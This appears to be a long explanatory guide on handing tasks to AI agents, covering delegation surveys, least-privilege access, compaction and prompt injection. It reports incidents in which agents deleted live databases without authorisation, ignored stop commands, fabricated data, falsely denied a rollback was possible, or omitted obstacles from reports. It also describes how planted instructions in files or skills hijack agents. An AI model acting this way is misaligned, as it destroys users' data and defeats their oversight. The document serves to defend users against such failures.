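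People's choices only partly follow these considerations. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 possible uses of AI, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

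Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Across all answers, 15% were in favor of handing over the entire task and 16% were in favor of handing over none of it. Opinion on personal finance was split, with 17% of answers at the top of the scale and 19% at the bottom.

Trust in the agent was strongly linked to how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a preference for almost half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after adjustment for the other factors.

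Respondents were told to assume that the AI could do the whole job, so their answers show what they would like to delegate but are weak evidence of whether they can judge an agent's competence. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some control. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, which may or may not include a final review.

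Communication also had the largest share of answers in favour of handing over the entire task, at 25%. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people felt when an agent actually sent an email for them. They watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, for five everyday tasks: finding a tuition deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

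The students rated the email moderately successful (3.70), but gave the agent their lowest trust score (3.10) and strongly wished it had asked before acting (4.65). All 20 complained that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first, even though the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged asking for the email to be sent but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. The students had much less desire for the agent to ask first when it checked the assignment (2.40), even though that task had higher stakes.

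Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work competently. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discontent may have been about quality. In the assignment task, the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it. The researchers say they can't tell whether the difference came from the email being irreversible, from another person seeing it, or from something else.

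Even so, the study suggests that users should decide before handing over a task whether they want the agent to take the last step, such as sending or submitting a document. A student who asks only for a draft can still send it a minute later. Similarly, an agent may be much better suited to preparing an order form or a job application than to submitting it.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people did when they could either use an application themselves or ask an assistant. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 small jobs in a website management program, such as finding a post and deleting it. 25 students could use the assistant as they liked, 25 were told to rely on it as much as possible, and 23 had no assistant.

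Students with access to the assistant did not use it noticeably less for riskier operations. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, and the differences between types of operation were not statistically significant. About half the variation in use came from differences between students, some of whom asked for help with many jobs and others hardly ever, even when instructed to rely on the assistant. The assistant reduced clicking but did not make the work measurably faster.

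Dizon and colleagues consider the result on risk inconclusive, because counting messages doesn't measure how carefully someone worded them. The students were also deleting records in a program built for the experiment, so they had little to lose. Still, if habit plays a large part in what people delegate, someone who uses an agent for everything may not consider that the next job is different.

### Can people predict where an agent will fail?

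*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people judge whether a model will answer a question correctly after seeing how it did on another. It uses about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because a few good answers had made them confident about questions it would get wrong.

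Those models answered questions and did not act as agents, and they are now far out of date. But ability is still uneven. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time when checking training runs but mostly fail on the inference code. Someone who had watched them check training runs could easily expect them to handle the inference code too.

Specialists have also misjudged how fast agents improve. In January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% time horizon of around five hours on METR's software tasks, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative, with ten months of the year left.

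Cotra was predicting general progress, not whether an agent can do a specific task such as merging two address books. But because agents are improving rapidly, a user's knowledge of what they can't do soon goes out of date. An agent that succeeded before may also fail later if the product's model changes or the next job contains something the last one didn't.

A small trial on the same kind of work is a better guide than a general impression. Before giving an agent a year of receipts, a user could have it sort copies of 20 receipts from last year, for which the correct totals are already known. The sample should include some awkward cases, such as a refund or a faded scan, because testing only clean receipts would make the agent look better than it is. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the agent is reliable, since an agent that gets one receipt in ten wrong would still sort all 20 correctly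 about one time in eight.

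## What can the agent reach and change?

A trial on 20 receipts gives some idea of how well an agent sorts receipts, but not of what else it could open, send or delete along the way. An agent that is good at the task can still do damage if it has access to something the task doesn't need.

### Where the access comes from

A local agent runs with the user's own privileges, so it can usually open the same files the user can, including tax returns. It can also change folders that sync with an online storage service, where deleting a file on the laptop may also delete it online and on the user's other devices.

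When someone links an email account to a chatbot, the chatbot can act in that account until the person removes the link. A browser that is already logged in gives similar access without being linked. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Agent mode opened Gmail without requiring approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for actions of that kind.

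The access that is easiest to overlook comes from passwords and keys saved in files. A key, or API token, is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service in place of a password. Developers often keep keys in settings files, and many other people keep passwords in a note or spreadsheet. The service normally checks whether the key is valid, not who is using it, so an agent that can read a file containing a key can do whatever the key allows. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a similar thing, called a capability, as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder has authorisation.

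A list of connected tools understates an agent's reach. Even if the list contains only a file reader, an editor and a shell, the agent can use the shell to run other programs, including ones that contact online services, and it can use a key from a forgotten file to access a service the user never connected.

Any software the agent runs also gets the agent's access. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent building a program that includes a malicious library. When the agent runs a routine build command, a script in the library reads the user's key for logging in to other computers.

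### PocketOS and the key made for another purpose

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the system that customers don't use. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the key it needed in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, and the volume, which held the live data, was gone in nine seconds with no prompt for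 confirmation.

PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane says that nobody there knew the key could also delete live data, that Railway gave no warning when they created it, and that they would never have stored it if they had known.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers were arriving to collect cars.

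Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which agrees with Crane about the deletion but not about the keys or the backups. Crane had written that every Railway key could in effect do anything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered keys for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project key could be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's key covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a key, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

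Both accounts may be partly right. Railway's keys differed in how much of the account they covered, but Abdelwahab describes none that allowed only one kind of action, such as managing web addresses. A key for staging alone would have kept the agent away from the live volume, but even the narrowest key available for managing the live service's addresses might have been able to delete the live data.

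Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all of it back. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but it deleted a volume at once when a program sent the request directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to both kinds of deletion.

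*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) quotes Railway's Sarah Bedell as saying that someone had "granted" a customer's rogue AI a key with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, because Crane and Railway's own announcement both say the agent found the key. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

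Someone at PocketOS could have found the key before handing over the job by searching the files the agent could read. That search might not have shown what the key could do, since the people who created it thought it only managed web addresses. When it's unclear what a key can do, moving it out of the agent's reach is safer than relying on its original purpose.

### Listing what the task needs

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko was still teaching from it in a computer security course in 2017 (*Principles*). Saltzer and Schroeder said the main benefit was limiting the damage from an accident or error, so the rule makes sense even for an agent that nobody suspects of bad intentions.

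They also recommended "fail-safe defaults", which means starting with no access and adding what is needed, rather than starting with full access and listing exceptions. If someone forgets to put a file on the list of permitted files, the agent can't open it and the user soon finds out. But the agent can still open a file that was left off a list of forbidden files, and nothing looks wrong.

Suppose a user wants an agent to enter a year of receipts in a spreadsheet and get the spreadsheet to an accountant. The user can list what the task requires under five headings and compare the list with what the agent may already have.

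| Action | What the task needs | What the agent may have |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The receipts and last year's spreadsheet | Every document in the user's account, the mailbox and any saved passwords |
| Change | One new spreadsheet | Every file the user can edit |
| Send | One email to the accountant | Email to anyone, from the user's address |
| Spend | The agent's usage fees | A shopping account with a saved card |
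| Delete | Nothing | Anything the user can delete |

The user can now limit the agent's access to what the job requires. They can copy the receipts and last year's spreadsheet into a new folder and keep the originals elsewhere. Emailed receipts can go into the same folder, so the mailbox doesn't have to be connected. The user then checks the folder for passwords and keys, disconnects any services the job doesn't need, and avoids giving the agent a browser logged in to a bank or a shop.

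Starting the agent in the new folder may not confine it there, so this is also the time to turn on a sandbox, if the product has one, and check that it excludes the originals. Working on copies then protects the originals from both overwriting and deletion. The user can check the totals and send the email themselves, so the agent has nothing to send. They can also cap usage fees if the product allows it.

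The user can test the limit by putting a harmless text file outside the folder and asking the agent to open it. If the agent succeeds, the limit isn't working. If it fails, the limit may be working, but the test doesn't prove it, because the agent might still be able to reach the file with a different tool.

Access should also end when the task does, which some products make difficult. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. This lingering access is less of a concern if the folder contains only copies.

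### What each limit leaves open

No single setting enforces the whole list. The table compares the main kinds of limit that a user might find in a product or set up separately.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on built-in tools | What the harness's own file reader and editor can do | Shell commands that reach the same files |
| Filters on shell commands | Commands that match a written pattern | Commands whose effects the pattern doesn't predict |
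| Sandbox | The files and networks that commands can reach | Everything inside the sandbox |
| Separate account for the agent | Everything outside that account's permissions | Whatever the user shares with it |
| Narrow key | The services, projects or actions the key covers | Mistakes within that coverage |
| Expiring key | How long the key works | Anything the agent does before it expires |

The defaults vary a lot between products. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that Cursor's built-in tools could read and change files outside the project without asking the user, while Gemini CLI's and VS Code Copilot's tools blocked such access. Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot had one that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none. Updates change these defaults, so users need to check the settings in their own version.

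The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code warns that limits also need to cover every route to the same data. To keep the agent out of a tax folder, for example, a user should both forbid that folder in the permission rules and exclude it from the sandbox.

The name of a setting can be misleading too. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software can supply a list called "allowed tools". According to Anthropic's documentation, the list approves those tools in advance but doesn't limit the agent to them. If the developer lists just the file reader and also chooses the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands. Anthropic also documents that rules denying an action apply in every mode, so a list of forbidden tools still works in this one.

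Claude Code also has an optional setting that restricts reading outside the working folders. With it on, the harness asks the user before running a shell command that it recognises as reading files outside those folders, even if the user has otherwise bypassed prompts. This is useful, but it has the usual weakness of a filter, since a command that the harness doesn't recognise can run without a prompt.

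Even a setting with a clear label may not do what the user expects. The Claude chatbot let users mark a tool as "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". When Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. They believe another AI model sometimes approved actions without showing the user, and they found no way to stop this other than blocking the tool. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first.

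Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully provided all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

Giving the agent a separate account on the computer avoids some of these gaps because the operating system applies file permissions to the shell as well as to the built-in tools. The user gives the agent its own login and shares one folder with it. This takes some setup, and the agent loses access to programs and settings that belong to the user's account. A separate account also doesn't limit what the agent does on the internet with a key it can still read.

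For online services, keys that give limited access and expire soon are better. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived keys, leaves none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects it covers. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool in a permitted project, and a key that lasts an hour leaves enough time for a nine-second deletion. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't go rogue because the connection has a fixed set of tools is therefore too strong.

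### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit deleted a live database that only a written limit protected. Replit lets people describe an app in ordinary language and has an agent build it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been using it for nine days when this happened. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of his app shared one database.

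Fortune reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) also quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings, but in connection with his complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Two days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin tried another freeze and wrote that Replit had no way to enforce one. By Lemkin's account, the agent broke that freeze within seconds of the post.

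The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that it couldn't restore the database. Replit's rollback feature recovered the data, which made the harm much smaller. The Stack called the affair a social media storm, partly because Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback. But an agent that was supposed to change nothing had still been able to delete live data, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called "unacceptable".

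Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted column, still carry over to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. The protection applies to the live database that Replit manages, so someone whose app stores data with another provider should check the permissions there.

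The freeze was an instruction, which is part of the model's context and can only make an action less likely. The new arrangement enforces the limit outside the model, with software that blocks the action whatever the model outputs. Crane drew the same conclusion after the PocketOS deletion, writing that an agent's standing instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

The instruction at PocketOS also had a gap in its wording. After the deletion, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a version control program, but it had deleted the volume through Railway. Most people would take such a rule to forbid deleting a database too, but a written rule leaves that interpretation to the model.

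The agent's widely publicized "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The agent wrote its explanation only after Crane asked for one, so the explanation isn't a record of what led to the deletion.

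A user can tell an instruction from an enforced limit by asking what would happen if the agent tried the forbidden action anyway. Replit's database would have allowed the change in July 2025, but the current setup should block it.

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course provider DataTalks.Club, chose enforced limits after a similar loss in March 2026. Claude Code had deleted the company's live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Grigorev's precautions included more backups and deletion protection, which makes the hosting service refuse to delete a database until someone turns the protection off. Chandler reports that none of the precautions involved changing the agent.

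Instructions are still necessary because technical limits can't cover most of what a person wants. For example, a sandbox can't make the agent leave personal purchases out of the accounts. An instruction is enough for that, because the user can easily correct a wrongly included restaurant bill.

### When limits get in the way

Strict limits can make an agent useless for legitimate work. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked software tests, program builds and access to graphics processors. The harness would then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off entirely. A looser limit may therefore protect users more than a strict one they turn off.

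Zhong and colleagues conclude that rules fixed in advance don't suit agents, because nobody can fully predict which files a task will need. This is a serious objection to the access list described here. They propose instead YoloFS, a filesystem that holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. During the run, it asks the user only about access that the rules don't already settle, such as an attempt to read a login key. In their tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it.

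YoloFS is a research system for Linux that covers only files. It might have prompted the user before the PocketOS agent opened the file containing the key, but it couldn't have stopped a deletion on Railway's servers. For email, payments and online databases, the user still has to decide beforehand what the agent can access or rely on limits set by the service.

The objection is also stronger for programming than for many everyday jobs. A programmer's agent may need compilers, libraries and settings from all over the computer. The receipts job needs one folder, and if the agent later needs a table of exchange rates, the user can add that file without removing the other limits.

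Someone who finds the full list too much trouble can still keep the most important restrictions, which are those on keys, sending, spending and original files that have no copy. An agent with broad access to a folder of copied receipts can make a mess of the spreadsheet, but the user can delete it and start again.

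## Is the information the agent will act on complete and trustworthy?

An agent with access only to a folder of copied receipts may still produce a useless spreadsheet if it misunderstands what the spreadsheet is for. Nearly all its information about the job comes from its context, which may lack something the agent needs or contain a request with several reasonable interpretations. Some of the information may be out of date at the start or be lost during the task, and some of the text may be instructions from people the user has never met.

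### Requests with more than one reading

In 76 of the 290 file reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent pursued the wrong goal. Clearer wording wouldn't have prevented all of these errors. For example, one agent deleted files that the user had asked it to rename.

But many everyday requests have several sensible readings, and agents still have trouble choosing between them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models struggle to work out what users intend and to respect unstated limits. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is describing a weakness in the kind of product it sells. The benchmark grades code against criteria written by open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score in Cognition's comparison, at 45.5%, and Anthropic later reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Code also loses marks for bugs and poor design, so these scores don't measure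 misunderstanding alone.

How an agent handles gaps can change from one model to the next. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. But a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, would go ahead without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. OpenAI cancelled that model's October release, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

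GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one commentator's view, though Mowshowitz also describes most user feedback as negative. A user who has learned when one version stops to ask questions can't assume the next will stop at the same points, so it is safer to answer those questions in the request.

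### Turning a vague request into a brief

Suppose a user types "sort out last year's receipts for my accountant". A person who had done the job before would know what this meant, but an agent has to choose between possible readings.

| Part of the request | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| "Sort out" | File the receipts by month; enter them in a spreadsheet; delete duplicates and unreadable scans |
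| "last year's" | The calendar year; the tax year |
| "receipts" | Everything in the receipts folder; emailed receipts too; business purchases only |
| "for my accountant" | Prepare something for the user to send; send it |

Even this short list gives 36 combinations. Many would only waste time, but two of the readings, deleting scans and sending the result, could do damage that is hard to undo. A written brief can settle the choice in a few minutes:

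> Enter last year's business receipts, January to December, in a spreadsheet that my accountant can use for my tax return. Use one row per receipt, with the date, supplier, amount, currency and file name. The 214 receipts are in the folder "Receipts copy". Follow the layout of "Expenses old.xlsx" in the same folder, but don't copy its figures. Save the result there as "Expenses new.xlsx". Don't delete, rename or edit any receipt, use any other folder, or send anything to anyone. If you can't tell whether a purchase was for business, enter it, mark the row "check" and carry on. If more than ten receipts are unreadable, or the job seems to need something I've ruled out, stop and ask me. Start your report with anything that blocked or limited the work. Then give the number of files you opened, the number of rows you entered, and a list of every file you left out, with the reason.

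These five headings are enough for a job at home, though older professions have their own formats for handing over work. The goal includes the purpose to help the agent make choices the brief doesn't mention. An agent that knows a spreadsheet is for a tax return has a reason to keep a foreign receipt in its original currency instead of guessing an exchange rate.

Counting the receipts beforehand makes the report much easier to check. If the agent enters 203 rows and lists eight files it left out, three are missing. The user learns that without opening a single receipt. (One scan might contain two receipts, so a mismatch can have an innocent cause.)

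The "when to ask" part specifies which doubts can wait. Without it, the agent might interrupt 30 times about small purchases or guess at all of them. OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it gets no reply, it makes "sensible assumptions" where appropriate. A user who will be away for an hour should say which assumptions are acceptable.

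Some evidence supports asking the agent to include obstacles in its report. OpenAI disclosed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend, according to the OpenAI summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

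The finding matters because users need to know when a file is missing. If the agent can't open March's receipts and leaves them out, the spreadsheet may still look finished. OpenAI tested its own instructions, so a sentence in a home user's brief may work less well. Omissions also became rarer but didn't disappear, which is another reason to count the files.

An agent may not follow the "off limits" lines, so the narrower access described earlier has to enforce them. In one of the file reports, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

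Before the agent starts, the user can reread the brief and ask the agent to list its assumptions. The list will include only the assumptions the agent has identified, and both may miss, for example, that a supplier changed its name in June and now appears twice in the accounts. A longer brief would catch more of these problems, but at some point writing it takes longer than entering the receipts by hand. It makes sense to give details about choices where a wrong guess would be harmful or hard to notice, and to leave minor choices, such as the font, to the agent.

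### Information that is out of date

A complete brief can still point to outdated information. Last year's spreadsheet might have an expense category that the tax authority has since abolished. A preferences file might name an accountant the user no longer employs. The agent may have no way to tell that a file is outdated unless something in the context gives its date or contradicts it.

Files also change while the agent works. If it lists the folder at nine o'clock and the user adds six receipts at ten, it may keep using the original list and miss the new receipts. The simplest precaution is not to change the folder until the agent has finished.

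Most of this is easy to check at handover. The user can look at the dates on the files and read the preferences and memory the product has saved. Finding all the standing instructions is harder because they may be spread over several files, including some the user wrote months ago and some the user didn't write.

### How compaction loses an instruction

Other information is there at the start but disappears when the harness compacts a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a session nears the limit, the harness typically has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from that summary. A condition the user typed once can easily be lost among thousands of lines of file names or email subjects.

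Whether the information fits within a model's token limit depends largely on the size of the job. Suppose that listing an email's sender, date and subject takes 60 tokens. Listing a test inbox of 200 messages takes 12,000 tokens, which a current model can handle easily. Listing an inbox of 20,000 messages takes 1.2 million, which would exceed even a million-token limit before the agent had opened any of them.

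### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described such a failure in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the student email experiment, to help manage email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it did well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue then connected it to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to".

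The agent began deleting messages anyway. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, published a description of Yue's screenshots and her explanation. According to Willison, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

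TechBriefly reports a loss of more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says "hundreds", while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

Yue wrote that the real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the original instruction in the process. She could see the session, and her account fits what compaction does. If the compaction summary kept the part about archiving and deleting old messages but dropped the condition, the agent would have had what looked like an order to clear the inbox.

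It is still one person's diagnosis, made soon after the event. CoClaw, a little-known site that reviewed the public record, points out that the material does not independently confirm compaction as the cause. When someone suggested that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something," in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the original instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop.

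The weeks of good results on the test inbox were evidence that the agent could sort email, but not that it could handle compaction, because the test inbox was probably too small to cause any. Similarly, a trial on 20 receipts can show whether the agent reads a faded scan correctly, but the full job may fail in a way that such a small trial can't. One solution is to split the full job into small sessions, for example by giving the agent one month of receipts per session and pasting in the brief each time.

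A user can also keep lasting rules in a file that survives compaction. 3DTested reports that OpenClaw's memory file, which the agent edited after the deletions, does this. Some other harnesses also reload a file of standing instructions. At handover, a user can check that the rule is in such a file, but usually can't see in advance what a summary will leave out.

Keeping the rule in context solves only part of the problem, because agents in the file reports more often ignored instructions they still had than lost instructions through compaction. Zhong and colleagues quote one agent's explanation that it concentrates on the problem and doesn't stop to check the rules. Without permission to delete email, an agent couldn't have cleared Yue's inbox, whether it lost the instruction or ignored it.

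### Instructions from outsiders

Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request and the material it reads as text in the same context. Software normally keeps commands and data apart, so a spreadsheet program doesn't execute a sentence typed in a cell. Language models don't separate them as firmly. Companies label the sources of text and train models to disregard instructions in documents, but this only makes the models less likely to follow them.

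For example, someone could add a line to one of the 214 receipts telling any AI assistant that reads it to send the other files somewhere. They don't need the user's password or access to the computer, because the agent reading the receipt already has access. In the file reports, the planted instructions were in project files, web pages and GitHub issues, the public pages where people report bugs. Some led agents to leak secrets, and others gave the attacker lasting access to the machine.

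When handing over a task, a user can tell roughly where the material comes from. Their own notes are fairly safe, while emails, downloads and web pages include other people's writing. The user can't reliably spot planted text, because it may be invisible on the page but readable by software, or it may be in an email that hasn't arrived yet. If the agent can browse the web, it will also choose pages the user has never seen.

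Published attack success rates show why trusting the model isn't enough. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that strong attacks from the testing firm Gray Swan succeeded about 5% of the time on a single attempt, about a third of the time given ten attempts, and 63% of the time given 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded about 40% of the time given ten attempts and almost always given 100, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently and been vulnerable to others.

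Those figures are a year old, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.5. A user can look for the equivalent figures in their model's system card and check how many attempts the attacker had. That number matters because an agent that reads an inbox gives outsiders another attempt with each email they send. But the testers were skilled and trying hard, and most people's receipts contain no attack, so the chance of an ordinary task going wrong from an attack is far below 5%.

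### Two rules of thumb

Since nobody can promise that a model will ignore planted text, the best-known advice is to limit what that text can make the agent do. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", set out the first rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents this.

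Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this by allowing an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval or another reliable check. The table applies the rule to some ordinary jobs.

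| Job | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing washing machines online, with no accounts connected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing the user's own notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entering receipts in a sandboxed folder with no network access | Yes | Yes | Only within the folder |
| Managing a live inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Strictly speaking, the receipts job breaks Meta's rule because the agent edits a spreadsheet. But a planted instruction could only spoil copies or falsify some entries, not send anything out. The live inbox has all three properties in full. A user could let the agent draft replies but not send or delete anything, though a draft can still expose its reader to a planted link or false information.

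A user can apply these rules without understanding how any particular attack works, but the rules have gaps. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads strangers' web pages and can place orders might follow a page's instructions and buy the wrong thing, even if it never sees a private file. The exception for supervision is weak if the user approves requests by reflex. The rules are also designed to stop attackers, and nobody attacked Yue, though removing her agent's ability to delete would still have saved her email.

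The hardest part may be deciding what counts as untrusted. Anyone in the company can add to a shared work folder, and so can a customer who sends in a form, even though the folder feels private.

### Skills and connectors

People also deliberately add instructions to an agent when they install extras such as skills and connectors, which may come from strangers. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness loads for a certain kind of job. A connector links the agent to a service such as a calendar or a database.

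*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) demonstrates the risk. A developer asks Cursor to make a change described in a ticket (a written work request). Cursor loads a small skill for reading and closing tickets, and the skill contains an instruction to delete a database table of insurance claims. The agent deletes the table and then confirms that it is gone. In Migdal's view, the agent had no reason to trust the skill less than the ticket.

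This was a controlled demonstration by Eve Security, which sells protection against such problems. It shows how a helper for closing tickets can become dangerous when the agent also has a database connection, but not how often real skills misbehave, because the company set up both the trap and the access. Migdal recommends placing a security product between the agent and the database, but a read-only login would have stopped the deletion for much less money.

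A skill is often a text file, so a user can read it before installing it and check for actions unrelated to its purpose, such as a formatting skill contacting a website, and for any scripts it runs. Someone who can't follow the scripts has to rely on the publisher's reputation or do without the skill. Reading the file once doesn't cover later updates or any further instructions the skill may fetch when it runs.

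Connectors are harder to inspect because the important part often runs on someone else's computer. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to discover and operate tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that no central authority checks whether these tools' names and descriptions fully cover what they do. A tool called "check calendar" could also do something else.

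Even honest tool descriptions can be hard to interpret. Yan had a Claude model label what 100 tools could do, such as send, spend or delete, from their names, descriptions and lists of inputs. The set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. The model's labels exactly matched human reviewers' labels for 69% of the tools and agreed on the main action for 90%. The reviewers worked from the same descriptions and never ran the tools, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the tools did only what their developers claimed.

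An ordinary user can do little about this beyond choosing connectors made by the company that runs the service and switching off any the current job doesn't need. Old connectors are easy to forget, and each adds more text written by other people to the agent's context.

### Private information the agent may pass on

An agent can also disclose the user's own information without any attack, while trying to complete its task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. A travel tool might request "relevant" user data, and the agent might take this to include more than the booking requires. Or the tool might request a passport number for a domestic flight that doesn't need one, because of a bug or because its developer wants the data.

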